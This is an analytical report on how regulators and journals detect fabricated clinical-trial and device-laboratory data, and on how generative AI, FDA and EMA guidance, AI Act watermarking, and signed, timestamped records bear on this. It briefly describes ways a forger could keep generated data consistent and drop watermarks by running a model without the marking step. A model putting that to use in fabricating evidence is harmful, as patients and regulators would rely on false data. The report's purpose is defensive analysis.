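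Source data verification (SDV) has never been able to show that the source records themselves are true. The 2024 review describes how monitors could truthfully report that they had verified all the data against the source, and how people then wrongly assumed the data were correct. But a forger who wrote every chart by hand got bored and made mistakes that a monitor could notice, whereas an AI model can keep a patient's history, medicines and complaints consistent from one visit to the next.

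A monitor can still catch the forgery by checking records the coordinator does not control, such as hospital appointments and laboratory results, or by counting the pills in returned bottles. If the hospital's system has no record of participant 0417, the chart is not reliable evidence, even if it looks convincing.

Proof that a person exists may not be enough to show that they took part in a trial. The European stroke trial included the names of real patients who had never joined, and only asking those patients could establish this. Monitors rarely ask participants directly, because privacy rules normally keep their names at the site and the sponsor knows them by number.

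A blood pressure reading that an AI note-taking tool has made up is harder to catch, because the visit really took place. The coordinator copies the figures from the signed note into the form, and the monitor confirms that they match. The checks that would expose participant 0417 find nothing wrong, because the appointment, laboratory results and pill count are all genuine. To catch the false reading, the monitor would need the recording of the conversation, if the clinic has kept it, or the readings stored in the blood-pressure device.

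SDV could even make such an error worse. Suppose a nurse correctly writes 142 on a worksheet and types it into the form, but the software's note has 124. A monitor who knows only about the note will raise a query, and a busy coordinator may change the right number to the wrong one. The audit trail will then show a proper reason for the change, that the form now agrees with the source.

Original records can easily go missing, as they did in ICON6, an older academic cancer trial. When a sponsor wanted to use the trial to support a marketing application, monitors spent 594 working days at its 63 sites checking data retrospectively. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, the notes of 12 of 456 patients could not be retrieved, although monitors could partly check almost all of these from laboratory reports, scans and other records. Real hospitals normally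 have some missing notes, so in a future trial with generated patients, the forged files might be more complete than the real ones.

### How often inspectors come

Monitors report to the sponsor, and a dishonest sponsor can choose not to send any, whereas inspectors report to the regulator. FDA inspects research under its Bioresearch Monitoring programme, whose aims include verifying "the accuracy, reliability, and integrity" of trial data, according to FDA's *CDER BIMO Metrics Fiscal Year 2023* (2024).

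The number of these inspections has recovered since the pandemic, from around 650 in fiscal year 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2024, according to *FDA BIMO inspection trends* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The figures below come from FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* and cover the inspections that FDA finished classifying that year. "Official action indicated" is the worst of the three possible outcomes.

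| Who FDA inspected | All products | Devices only | Official action indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators (the doctors in charge of sites) | 609 | 89 | 15 |
| Sponsors and the firms that run trials for them | 99 | 25 | 1 |
| Bioequivalence studies, including their laboratories | 137 | 0 | 1 |
| Laboratories under good laboratory practice rules | 44 | 5 | 0 |

The last row stands out because FDA has received fabricated animal data from device laboratories. FDA's device centre completed nine inspections of laboratories under these rules in 2020, one in 2021, seven in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024, a total of 24 worldwide in five years. A contract laboratory that forged its reports could reasonably expect never to be inspected.

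FDA counts inspections but doesn't publish the share of trial sites that its inspectors visit. The share must be small, because a single large trial can have more than a hundred sites. Suppose an application relies on 150 sites and inspectors visit four, chosen at random. If one site had invented its data, the chance that they would visit it is less than 3%. If ten had, the chance of visiting at least one is about 24%.

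Inspectors improve their odds of finding problems by choosing sites deliberately. FDA's drug centre asks sponsors for a table listing each site's enrolment, results and departures from the protocol. A site that enrolled many participants, or where the drug worked unusually well, is an obvious choice. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* notes that in 2024 FDA signed a three-year agreement with CluePoints to develop AI for overseeing trials. CluePoints is the company whose statistical tests identified the false centre in the stroke trial.

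A forger can avoid attention by inventing a few unremarkable patients at a small site, but such a site has little effect on a trial's result. This way of selecting sites therefore makes sense for protecting approval decisions, but it leaves detecting small-scale fabrication mostly to the sponsor's monitors.

In the EU, inspectors work for national authorities, and EMA coordinates the inspections that its scientific committee requests. These inspectors, too, can visit only a few sites for each application.

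### What inspectors can do that monitors can't

An FDA inspector usually arrives with data listings from the sponsor's application and compares them with the site's own records, including charts, consent forms, drug delivery records, laboratory reports and letters to and from the sponsor. FDA issued final guidance on such inspections in December 2025. *FDA guidance (Dec 2025)*, a summary by the Portuguese technology institute IPN, notes that FDA expects access to electronic systems as well as paper records.

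This comparison is stronger than SDV because FDA already holds the sponsor's version. If the sponsor changed a value before submitting the data, the listing and the chart will differ, and nobody can alter FDA's copy to hide the change. The comparison does not help with participant 0417, because the listing and the chart both contain 142.

Inspectors can also question the people who wrote the records in person, which can reveal problems that the records don't show. In a recent case at a Mexican drug factory, which did not involve a clinical trial, a microbiologist had documented the collection of routine samples. The records were in order, but under questioning by FDA the microbiologist admitted that nobody had taken the samples (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*). In another case that Eglovitch describes, inspectors compared a Minnesota laboratory's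 report on an animal study with its raw data and found that the report had omitted the deaths of two male rats.

Most of the problems FDA's inspectors commonly find at trial sites are less dramatic, including departures from the protocol, inadequate case histories, poor control of the trial drug and problems with consent. Of the 609 inspections of clinical investigators in 2024, 484 led to no action. FDA doesn't report how many of the rest involved invented data.

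During the pandemic FDA began to replace some visits with remote assessments, in which staff review records that a firm sends and talk to its employees by video. These are voluntary, and FDA states that they are not equivalent to an inspection. It still completed 75 in 2024, and 48 covered laboratories that analyse blood samples for bioequivalence studies. These laboratories seem a poor choice for remote assessment. The swapped samples at Indian contractors came from this kind of study, and a remote reviewer cannot open the freezer to count the tubes, while a firm that controls which files appear on the screen has the best opportunity to show generated ones.

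### What a spreadsheet reveals

Reviewers seldom see patients' charts, so their ability to notice false data depends on how much detail the sponsor sends. Sponsors usually send more to FDA than to EMA. The clearest evidence of how much this detail matters comes from a medical journal.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020 (Carlisle, 2020, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*). He had spreadsheets of patient-level data for 153 of them and only the manuscript and supporting documents for the other 373.

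| | With patient-level data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| Trials with false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Trials that Carlisle considered fatally flawed | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Some of this gap arose because, until early 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. After that, the journal requested them routinely from authors in seven countries, including China, India, Egypt and Japan. Of the 137 spreadsheets that Carlisle then analysed, 59 (43%) contained false data. Selecting suspicious trials therefore does not fully explain the high rate, although the rate may not hold for countries that the journal left out.

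The summary statistics in the manuscripts did not reveal most of the trials with false data. Carlisle used a standard test to check whether random allocation could have produced the averages and spreads that each manuscript reported for its patients at the start of the trial. For 61 of the 73 trials with false data, honest trials would produce results at least as unusual 1% of the time or more. An editor who requested spreadsheets only when a trial fell below that 1% threshold would have missed those 61.

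A paper typically gives an average and a spread for about five starting measurements in each group. The typical spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, which Carlisle checked for repeated blocks, impossible values and odd sequences of digits. One file had 536 rows and 91 columns, and Carlisle could see the copied segments only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. Three trials by the same authors shared some participants, with the ages, heights or weights altered. In another case, the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

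Carlisle spent hours editing two of the fatally flawed papers before noticing any problem, and admits finding false data on a second or third look at files that had seemed fine. The label "false" also covers calculation errors, some of them innocent, and the journal published two of the trials after the authors fixed what seemed to be honest mistakes. The verdicts depend on one editor's judgement, and Carlisle says personal bias against certain countries may have affected them.

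*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) is a follow-up covering 209 of the later submissions. The 35 trials with the worst problems all had patient-level data available, and each took place at a single centre. They had somewhat fewer authors than the rest, but size, funding and registration did not reliably distinguish them. The finding about data availability is partly circular, because editors are unlikely to find false patient data without the file. The single-centre finding matters for regulators because bioequivalence studies and laboratory tests also tend to come from one place.

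Asking for data also changes what authors do. The journal requested patient-level data for 68 trials in 2023 and 2024 and received it for 59. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that six groups wrote back that they had found errors in their own manuscripts, and another withdrew its paper without sending anything.

The 44% figure is a poor guide to drug applications. Company trials get far more monitoring and data management, and are far more likely to be inspected, than the work of most hospital researchers who write for *Anaesthesia*. EMA's reviewers also receive long study reports and some individual data, so they have more to check than a journal editor with a ten-page manuscript. The difference between the columns probably does apply to drug applications, because a reviewer who has only averages is unlikely to notice that patient 31 and patient 212 are the same person.

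It is unclear how long this advantage will last. Most of what Carlisle describes was done by copying and pasting, and generated patient data need not contain repeated blocks. Patient-level data give a reviewer many more chances than summaries do to catch a generated trial, but they don't make catching it nearly certain, as they do for a copied trial.

### EMA's experiment with patient-level data

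EMA began its pilot in September 2022 to find out whether its reviewers should analyse patient-level data themselves. By December 2023 the pilot had included five applications, and EMA then surveyed the participants. Of the respondents, 83% saw added value for assessing medicines in at least one area, such as a better understanding of the results or fewer questions to the company. When asked about choosing which sites to inspect, 93% saw value, mainly because inspectors could identify suitable sites earlier.

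The survey collected opinions about five applications from people who had agreed to take part. Companies also joined voluntarily, and one that had invented its data would be unlikely to volunteer. The survey is decent evidence that European regulators find the data useful, but the pilot did not test whether they could detect fraud.

The interim report recommended considering a generic medicine for the next phase. A generic would have been the most relevant test for fabrication, given what inspectors found at Panexcell and Synapse. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) lists ten procedures as of June 2025, including two biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) but no generic. EMA had selected 13 procedures by December 2025, according to *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (EMA, 2026).

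A parallel project deals with animal studies of medicines. By the end of 2025, EMA had received datasets in a standard electronic format for 27 applications and had analysed 15 of them. In this format, each animal's weight has its own row, so software can compare it with the weights in every earlier study. FDA's analysts used the same kind of comparison to expose the device laboratory CCIC.

EMA's reviewers will need more staff to use such data widely. According to the interim report, European regulators have limited knowledge of trial data standards and too few statistical programmers. The report proposes simple analyses for every application and deeper ones for complex or contentious cases.

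### Will European law require the data?

EU law allows regulators to request patient-level data, but companies do not have to include it when they apply. According to EMA's interim report, the European Commission's proposal to reform the pharmaceutical legislation would require companies to submit clinical study data with each initial application.

It is less clear whether the final law requires systematic submission of patient-level data. In January 2026, EMA's data steering group described the pilot as supporting "the upcoming implementation of the new pharmaceutical legislation". EMA also writes in its annual report for 2025 that it is preparing "in anticipation of systematic submissions" of these data. Both statements suggest that EMA expects a requirement, but neither cites an adopted article that imposes one. According to Psarelli's timeline, the new legislation will come into force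 in 2028 or later, so most EMA reviewers will probably work without these datasets for some years.

If the requirement does take effect, EMA's reviewers will be able to rerun the analysis, look for duplicates and compare sites, as FDA's reviewers can now, but the requirement won't help them check the data against patients' charts.

### Devices

FDA's device centre does not require the standard patient-level tables that drug companies submit. It receives test reports, often complete ones that list each animal's weight and scores, and clinical results for devices that need a trial. Its analysts could match guinea pigs across companies only because the reports included the weights and FDA had kept every report.

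European device makers send their files to a notified body. Under the EU's device regulation, these files must include study protocols, methods of analysis, summaries of the data and conclusions. The notified body can demand further tests or evidence, but the rules do not routinely require manufacturers to submit patient-level data.

Europe has about 50 notified bodies for medical devices, and each holds only its own clients' files. If a contract laboratory sold the same guinea pig results to two catheter makers, one certified in Germany and the other in Ireland, neither reviewer would have both reports, and no shared archive exists in which a third person could compare them. FDA's warnings about Chinese laboratories are public, so a notified body can refuse reports from the firms that FDA has named, but it has much less chance of discovering an offender that FDA has not named.

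### Data that arrive during the trial

Normally sites report to the sponsor, the sponsor analyses the data, and FDA receives them months or years later. In April 2026 FDA announced an experiment in which it follows certain results from two "real-time" trials while they are running. One is TRAVERSE, an AstraZeneca study of patients with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. *FDA launches pilot for real-time clinical trials* (Beaney, 2026) lists MD Anderson Cancer Center and the University of Pennsylvania as participating centres. The other is an Amgen trial in small cell lung cancer.

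A platform from Paradigm Health automates data collection and analysis and reports key safety and efficacy findings to the sponsor and FDA at the same time, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026). FDA said it had already received and validated signals from the AstraZeneca trial.

The arrangement is meant to get data to the agency faster. In FDA's announcement, commissioner Marty Makary complained that key signals can take years to reach the agency. The arrangement could also help against fabrication, because a regulator that receives data early has a copy that the sponsor cannot later revise. A site that invented patients would also have to do so month by month, without knowing how the trial will turn out.

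The experiment currently delivers little of this benefit. FDA will monitor high-level signals and won't collect all the patient-level data, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* adds that sponsors agree in advance which safety and efficacy measures FDA will see. If FDA learns in May that 12 of 20 patients responded, and the final application reports 14 of the same 20, FDA can ask about the difference, but its early copy won't show which two patients changed. If the company replaces two patients and keeps the total at 12, FDA's copy won't reveal the change.

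FDA also asked for comments on a wider pilot, which Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) reported could start that summer. Companies and academics responded by asking the agency to clarify its aims and set up a governance structure with specific goals and metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. One useful goal would be to store each patient's values with FDA, or with someone else the sponsor does not control, on the day they reach the platform. The platform already handles the data, so this would cost far less than another round of visits to compare patients' charts with the data.

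## Do the regulators' rules on AI address fabricated evidence?

FDA and EMA have written a good deal about AI since 2024, mostly for drug companies that use it to predict side effects, analyse trial results or inspect vials. None of it covers using AI to invent a patient and presenting that patient as real. That may not matter if the ordinary law against false data is enough.

### FDA's seven steps

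The main American document is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for companies that use AI to produce information or data to support a decision about a drug. Under the draft, a company first defines the question the model will help answer, describes the model's role and rates the risk. It then plans how to show the model is trustworthy, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

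The risk depends on how much a decision relies on the model rather than other evidence, and on how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so participants stay in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to pick low-risk participants who can go home. The risk is high because the decision would rely on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. In the other example, software checks how full each vial is, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so FDA rates the risk as medium.

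FDA may ask a company how it built a high-risk model, what data it trained the model on and how it kept the test data separate. The training and test data should be accurate, complete and traceable, so a company that trained its model on data from invented patients would break the guidance. But these requirements apply only to the data behind a model, and most trial data are never used to train or test one.

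Read literally, the draft also covers fabrication. The coordinator who generated participant 0417 used AI to produce data that would support a regulatory decision. FDA exempts AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, but not if it affects the reliability of a study's results. Under the draft, the coordinator should therefore have written a plan to establish the model's credibility and, ideally, discussed it with FDA in advance.

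The draft also focuses on drugs. FDA refers companies to separate guidance for devices, so the draft has little bearing on the contract laboratories that sent FDA made-up animal weights.

FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, so this one would not bind anyone even in its final form. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* notes that it was still a draft more than a year after comments closed in April 2025, and FDA does not appear to have finalised it since. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that FDA's drug centre has added a related document, on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations, to its agenda of 85 planned documents. FDA doesn't have to follow the agenda.

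### EMA's paper and the joint principles

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) is final and in some ways stricter. If a trial relies heavily on an AI model that EMA has not already qualified for that use, EMA may ask for the full architecture, development logs and training data, either when the company applies or during an inspection. In late-stage trials, companies also have to freeze their models before anyone learns which participants received the drug. This prevents one kind of cheating, which is adjusting the model afterwards until the drug looks better.

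The paper's section on "integrity aspects" is about whether someone could extract personal data from a trained model. EMA discusses synthetic data only as a way to expand a training set. In discussing leaflets and other product information, it warns that generative language models are prone to "plausible but erroneous or incomplete output" and wants people to check the text before a company submits it. That phrase also describes the blood pressure that note-writing software invented for a visit, but EMA's warning is about product information.

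EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten short principles that the two agencies agreed on in January 2026. Under the sixth, companies should document "data source provenance" in a "detailed, traceable, and verifiable manner". This is the closest that either agency's AI guidance comes to requiring proof of origin. But the coordinator could still document a clinic visit on 3 March, in detail, as the source of participant 0417's fabricated data. The most useful word in the principle is "verifiable", but the agencies do not explain who would verify the documentation or against what.

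The principles aren't legally binding either, although Osborne Clarke's *EU pharma regulators publish annual AI observatory report* (2026) predicts that EMA's assessors will use them as a reference point.

### Annex 22

On 7 July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a planned annex on AI to the EU's manufacturing rules, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The draft sets requirements for choosing, training and validating models used to make medicines, and for human review where necessary, according to ECA Academy's *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*.

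The draft covers only models that stop learning once they are in use and always give the same output for the same input, according to cgmptrend's blog post *Annex 22* (2025). That excludes generative AI, which the draft tells manufacturers to keep out of critical tasks. This would keep factories that follow the rules from letting a chatbot write their test records, but it may not deter those that already break the rules by recording samples nobody took, as a microbiologist at a Mexican factory admitted to FDA's inspectors.

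Regulators have finished reviewing the comments on Annex 22, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The software vendor SciLife reports that EMA's inspectors aim to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, and that nobody has announced when it will take effect. Since the annex covers manufacturing, it won't apply to clinical trials.

### The EU's duty to mark generated content

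Article 50 of the EU's AI Act looks more promising because it requires companies that make AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act sets a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add the marks.

The duty covers only some trial data. It covers a generated visit note, which is text, and a fake photograph of a retina, which is an image. A table of blood pressures that a chatbot writes out is arguably text too, although Article 50 doesn't mention numerical data. But chatbots often produce a large table by writing a short program that draws random numbers, so the AI generates the program and ordinary software generates the blood pressures. The Act also exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific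 research, which may include specialised generators of synthetic patients.

Even where the duty applies, the mark is easy to lose. When the coordinator types 142 into the trial database, any watermark in the chatbot's text is not carried over. Marks in images are harder to remove, so a regulator that ran a detector on every scan might catch a forger who used a popular image generator and took no precautions. A more careful forger could download a model and run it without the marking step.

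Article 50 also requires some users to disclose generated content, but the duty covers only deepfakes and text published to inform the public, so it doesn't apply to a patient's chart. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI, but the law firm Ropes & Gray writes that most AI systems used in drug development won't count as high-risk. The firm adds that the United States has no statute or regulation that expressly addresses AI.

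### Rules for people who declare their AI

| Text | Status | Who has to act | Closest provision to fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's 2025 guidance | Draft, not binding | Companies that rely on a model's output | Accurate, traceable data for training and testing |
| EMA's 2024 paper | Final, not binding | Companies that use AI for medicines | Documented data sources; frozen models |
| Joint principles | Final, not binding | Companies that use AI for medicines | Documented "data source provenance" |
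| Annex 22 | Draft | Drug manufacturers | No generative AI in critical tasks |
| Article 50 | Law | Makers of generators and some users | Marks on generated text and images |

Under the first four texts, a company tells the regulator that it used AI, or keeps records for inspectors, and the regulator then decides how much evidence to ask for. This suits a company that wants to use a model to choose which patients can go home, because it needs the regulator to accept the model. But someone who uses AI to fabricate data won't declare it, because the fraud depends on the regulator believing that no model was involved.

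The rules rely on companies to disclose synthetic data, so inspectors and statisticians have to find any that are hidden. None of the AI documents gives them a new way to do this. The paperwork falls on honest companies, because a sponsor that openly uses synthetic data has to describe where they came from, while a site that hides them files the same forms as everyone else.

### Is the existing law enough?

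There is a good case for leaving the rules as they are, because fabricating evidence is already unlawful whatever tool the forger uses. In a footnote to its draft, FDA writes that the use of AI must comply with all applicable requirements, including section 505 of the main US drug law and part 312 of its own regulations. Section 505 lets FDA withdraw a drug's approval if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. Part 312 lets it disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately submits false information. Both provisions apply however the person made up the data. In another footnote, on safety monitoring after approval, FDA holds companies responsible "regardless of the technology utilized".

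Neutral rules like these also work better in court. If the law had a separate offence of fabricating data with AI, FDA would have to prove that the forger used AI, and the offence would not cover someone who filled a spreadsheet with random numbers. Under the present rules, FDA did not have to prove how CCIC, the laboratory with the photocopied records, had produced each number.

Neutral rules also don't go out of date. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official listed as a contact for the 2025 draft, told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which is "very slow" in the age of AI. A rule about particular tools could be obsolete before FDA published it.

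This is convincing as far as penalties go, but a penalty deters only people who think they might be caught. Suppose inventing an animal study saves a laboratory $20,000, and exposure would cost it $2 million in lost business. If FDA catches 2% of invented studies, the expected loss from each one is $40,000, so a laboratory would lose money on average by fabricating. If an AI generator cuts the chance of being caught to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $10,000, and fabrication becomes profitable under the same law. To restore the old deterrent through penalties alone, regulators would have to raise the cost of exposure to $8 million, and a laboratory worth $2 million can't lose that much.

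The existing rules do make a forger easier to catch in one way. They require companies to keep audit trails and source records and to let inspectors see them, so a forger has to invent those too. That was a lot of work when people had to write every chart by hand, but software has made it much easier, so the same rules now provide less protection.

The people who want neutral rules are probably right that regulators don't need a ban on AI forgery. But the rules don't require evidence the applicant could not have produced alone. Such a requirement need not mention AI, and it would also have exposed the technicians at Mid-Link who made up animal weights by hand.

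### Where a rule about AI would help

AI-specific rules can do more about unintended false data than about deliberate fabrication. A doctor who unknowingly signs a note containing an invented blood pressure has no reason to hide that software wrote it. If the rules required clinics to record which values came from AI note-taking tools, most would presumably comply, and monitors would know which readings to check against the device.

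It isn't clear whether FDA's draft covers these tools. A hospital buys the software to save doctors' time, which sounds like the kind of use that FDA exempts for efficiency. But the exemption does not apply if the software affects the reliability of a study's results, as it does when a trial takes its data from the notes. The sponsor, which would have to do the seven-step assessment, may not know that the hospital uses the software.

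In RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, Fakhouri says the "tricky" part is AI that is used to run a trial or make a drug and never appears in the application, but that an inspector can still ask about. She wants more FDA guidance on it, and the document that the drug centre added to its agenda in July 2026 could provide some.

### What officials have said

The clearest statement on AI and trial fraud by a senior official is still from October 2024, when Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, warned generic drug makers that AI would expose cheats. He was answering a question about the growing use of AI by the agency and the industry, and he also urged companies to hire reputable firms for their clinical studies. In Citeline's report of the speech, he did not discuss how AI could help people cheat.

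Marty Makary, who became FDA commissioner in 2025, talked mostly about products. In January 2026 he promised a new regulatory framework for AI, with a "deregulatory direction for low-risk products", according to Ropes & Gray. The agency still calls a framework a key priority on its website, where it now refers to AI as "super intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

European regulators discussed the need for "pragmatic guardrails" for AI at a forum that EMA held in December 2025. EMA's (2026) report on the event is mostly about getting more data and using AI to work faster. When it discusses trust in AI, the risk it raises is bias, and its account of the regulators' discussions does not mention fabrication.

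### What regulators do with their own AI

Regulators mostly use AI to search and write documents. FDA staff have an agency-wide language model called Elsa, which draws its answers from databases of trusted information for each part of the agency. They can use it to summarise industry comments or compile a submission history going back years, according to PharmaVoice. In December 2025 FDA announced that it would also use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, to support reviews and inspections.

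FDA reported 148% more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, but this is poor evidence of better fraud detection, because the count includes tools for drafting emails as well as tools for comparing guinea pig data. The best evidence that FDA uses AI to look for unusual trial data is its 2024 agreement with the software company CluePoints. In its letters to device laboratories, FDA credits "data analysis" without saying whether that included AI.

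European regulators use AI mainly for knowledge mining, personal productivity and automating routine work, according to Osborne Clarke. Since 2025, EMA staff have been able to search companies' initial applications with a tool called Scientific Explorer. National agencies have reported 61 uses of AI, and a joint group is building a library of tested prompts for drafting, summarising and quality checks. The group also lists "research integrity and intellectual property" as a research priority, but it concedes that regulators' tools for auditing AI have not kept up with the technology's adoption.

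Regulators may be doing some detection work they haven't disclosed, since a regulator with a reliable test for generated data has good reason to keep it secret.

European regulators also have less data to test, because they seldom receive patient-level datasets. EMA expects the new pharmaceutical law to let companies submit "raw data", its older term for these datasets, and to let regulators use AI. On 2 December 2026, ECA Academy posted a news item headed "EU Pharma Package: Final Approval".

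### Has the turnover at FDA slowed this work?

FDA's leadership has been unstable this year. Commissioner Makary resigned in May 2026, and the agency also lost its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, and its acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha. Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner and then submitted a resignation effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Sara Brenner, the agency's second-in-command until May, is the new acting commissioner. Acting heads can typically serve for only 210 days, and *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (ABC News, 2026) describes Senate confirmation of a permanent commissioner as increasingly unlikely.

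The AI guidance had already been a draft for 16 months when Makary left, so the turnover did not cause the delay, though it may prolong it. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice in July that FDA's policy on companies' use of AI had not changed and that she did not expect it to. She expected setbacks mainly in the agency's own use of AI, where she found it unclear who was in charge. That is a problem for fraud detection, because comparing data across the agency's centres requires someone with authority over all of them.

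FDA also kept acting against fabricated data after Makary left. In June 2026, it issued its letter rejecting CCIC's studies and the latest version of its notice on data integrity.

Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) warns that policies Makary's FDA announced through press releases, podcasts and journal articles are easier to reverse than formal guidance. Diamantas has since confirmed that Makary's informal statements are not official policy. The experiment with real-time trial data could be vulnerable to reversal, although FDA asked for public comments before expanding it.

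Staff cuts may have done more harm than the leadership changes. FDA's device centre lost many of its AI and digital health staff in layoffs early in President Trump's second term, according to Citeline. That centre receives the animal studies from contract laboratories.

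## Could signed records and independent copies prove origin?

Under current rules, a contract laboratory can produce every record of a test by itself, including the instrument file and the serial number typed beside it. Cryptography could change part of this by marking a record so that only one particular device could have produced it, and by showing that the record existed by a certain date. Web browsers and software updates have relied on the same methods for decades. These methods are much better at showing that nobody has changed a record than at showing that the record was true to begin with.

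### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. With SHA-256, a very common method, the code is always 64 characters long, however large the file is. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so anyone who kept the code can check years later whether the file has changed.

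A hash doesn't hide a short value, though. There are only about 20,000 plausible blood pressure readings, and a laptop can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. A site that sends hashes to an outsider has to add a long random number to each reading before hashing it, and keep that number.

A digital signature shows whose key approved a file. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software calculates the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the result, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. To know whose public key it is, the checker needs a certificate, a statement signed by someone trustworthy that the key belongs to a given person or machine. *Provenance Threat Modeling* (Hambolu, Yu and colleagues, 2017) points out that signatures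 also work against their owners, because an investigator who finds bad data can identify the signer.

EMA already asks for something similar when people sign trial documents electronically. Any change to a signed record should make the signature visibly invalid. But most trial software runs on "closed" systems, whose owner knows every user, and for these EMA only asks the owner to prove during validation that the signature function works. So the doctor's approval of participant 0417, the generated patient in the blood-pressure trial, could be just a login and a database entry.

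A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service. The laboratory sends the service the hash of a file, and the service adds the time from its own clock, signs both and sends them back. It never receives the file itself, so patients' data stay where they are. The timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain time, but not that it was new. If that matters, the service can publish a random number each morning for the instrument to include in its files, so that a file containing that number can't be from an earlier day.

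### A signed file, checked six years later

Suppose a contract laboratory tests the material of a new catheter on cultured cells. It measures how many cells survive with a plate reader, which has a private key stored in a chip. The reader's manufacturer put the key there and issued a certificate linking the matching public key to serial number 5521.

On 12 May 2027 a technician inserts a 96-well plate into a plate reader. The reader measures the wells and writes a file containing the 96 values, the reader's serial number, the time on its clock and a running count of every plate it has measured. It hashes the file and signs the hash. The laboratory's software sends the hash to a timestamp service, which stamps it at 14:07. The laboratory gives the file, signature, certificate and timestamp to the catheter company, which submits them to FDA.

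In 2033 the catheter is causing more reactions than it should, and a reviewer goes back to the test.

| What the reviewer checks | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|
| The file still gives the hash that the reader signed | Anyone changing a value after the reader signed it |
| The signature fits the public key of reader 5521 | A file that somebody generated without the reader's key |
| The certificate comes from the manufacturer, which has not reported the key stolen | A key that the forger made at home |
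| The timestamp is valid for the same hash | A laboratory that turned back the reader's clock |
| The plate counts in the laboratory's files have no gaps | A laboratory that repeated the test until it passed and kept only the last result |

If someone had changed one well from 0.41 to 0.81, the hash check would fail, although it wouldn't show which value had changed. The reviewer needs the laboratory's other files to check the plate counts, but the other checks together take a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

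Timestamps alone would have helped in some of FDA's recent cases. If the Chinese laboratory Kerbio had scanned and timestamped its records each day, the old records that an investigator saw an employee filling in would all have been stamped with the date of that visit. At CCIC, staff added files just before FDA arrived, and earlier timestamps could have supported or refuted their explanation.

The reviewer in 2033 still doesn't know whether the wells contained fluid from the catheter. A technician could have filled the plate with healthy cells and plain fluid, and the data would still pass every check.

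### A copy outside the sponsor's hands

A signature can show that a file has changed, but recovering the original requires a copy kept by somebody else. Under EMA's guideline on computerised systems, the sponsor should not have exclusive control of trial data "at any point in time", and anyone should be able to verify the sponsor's data against a copy that the sponsor does not control.

EMA does not accept a central server that only the sponsor controls, or one run by a contractor that isn't independent of the sponsor. An independent contractor can host the data, but the sponsor can't be the one to pass the investigator's copy along, because it would then have sole control for a while. The investigator should be able to download a certified copy at the time, without advanced technical skills. Before investigators lose access to the database at the end of a trial, they should receive a full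 copy with its audit trail and have time to check it.

Signed records and independent copies protect well against a sponsor that alters or loses data. When a contractor for Applied Therapeutics deleted the test scores of 47 children along with their audit trails, copies at the sites would have let FDA continue its work. These safeguards do not protect against fraud by the site, because the person who keeps the independent copy may have invented the patient. They also do not cover laboratory tests of devices, where the firm that makes the measurement may hold the only original.

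In these cases, the copy has to go to someone with no stake in the result, such as the regulator or an archive it approves, before anyone knows how the study will turn out. If full copies are too large or too sensitive to send, hashes would give some of the same protection. The blood-pressure trial's 15,000 readings would produce 480 kilobytes of hashes, less than a typical phone photo.

FDA exposed CCIC by comparing animals' weights across reports, which it could not have done with hashes alone. Two reports with the same weights but different title pages have completely different hashes. A hash also cannot restore a file that the laboratory has lost.

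### Has a ledger worked in a real trial?

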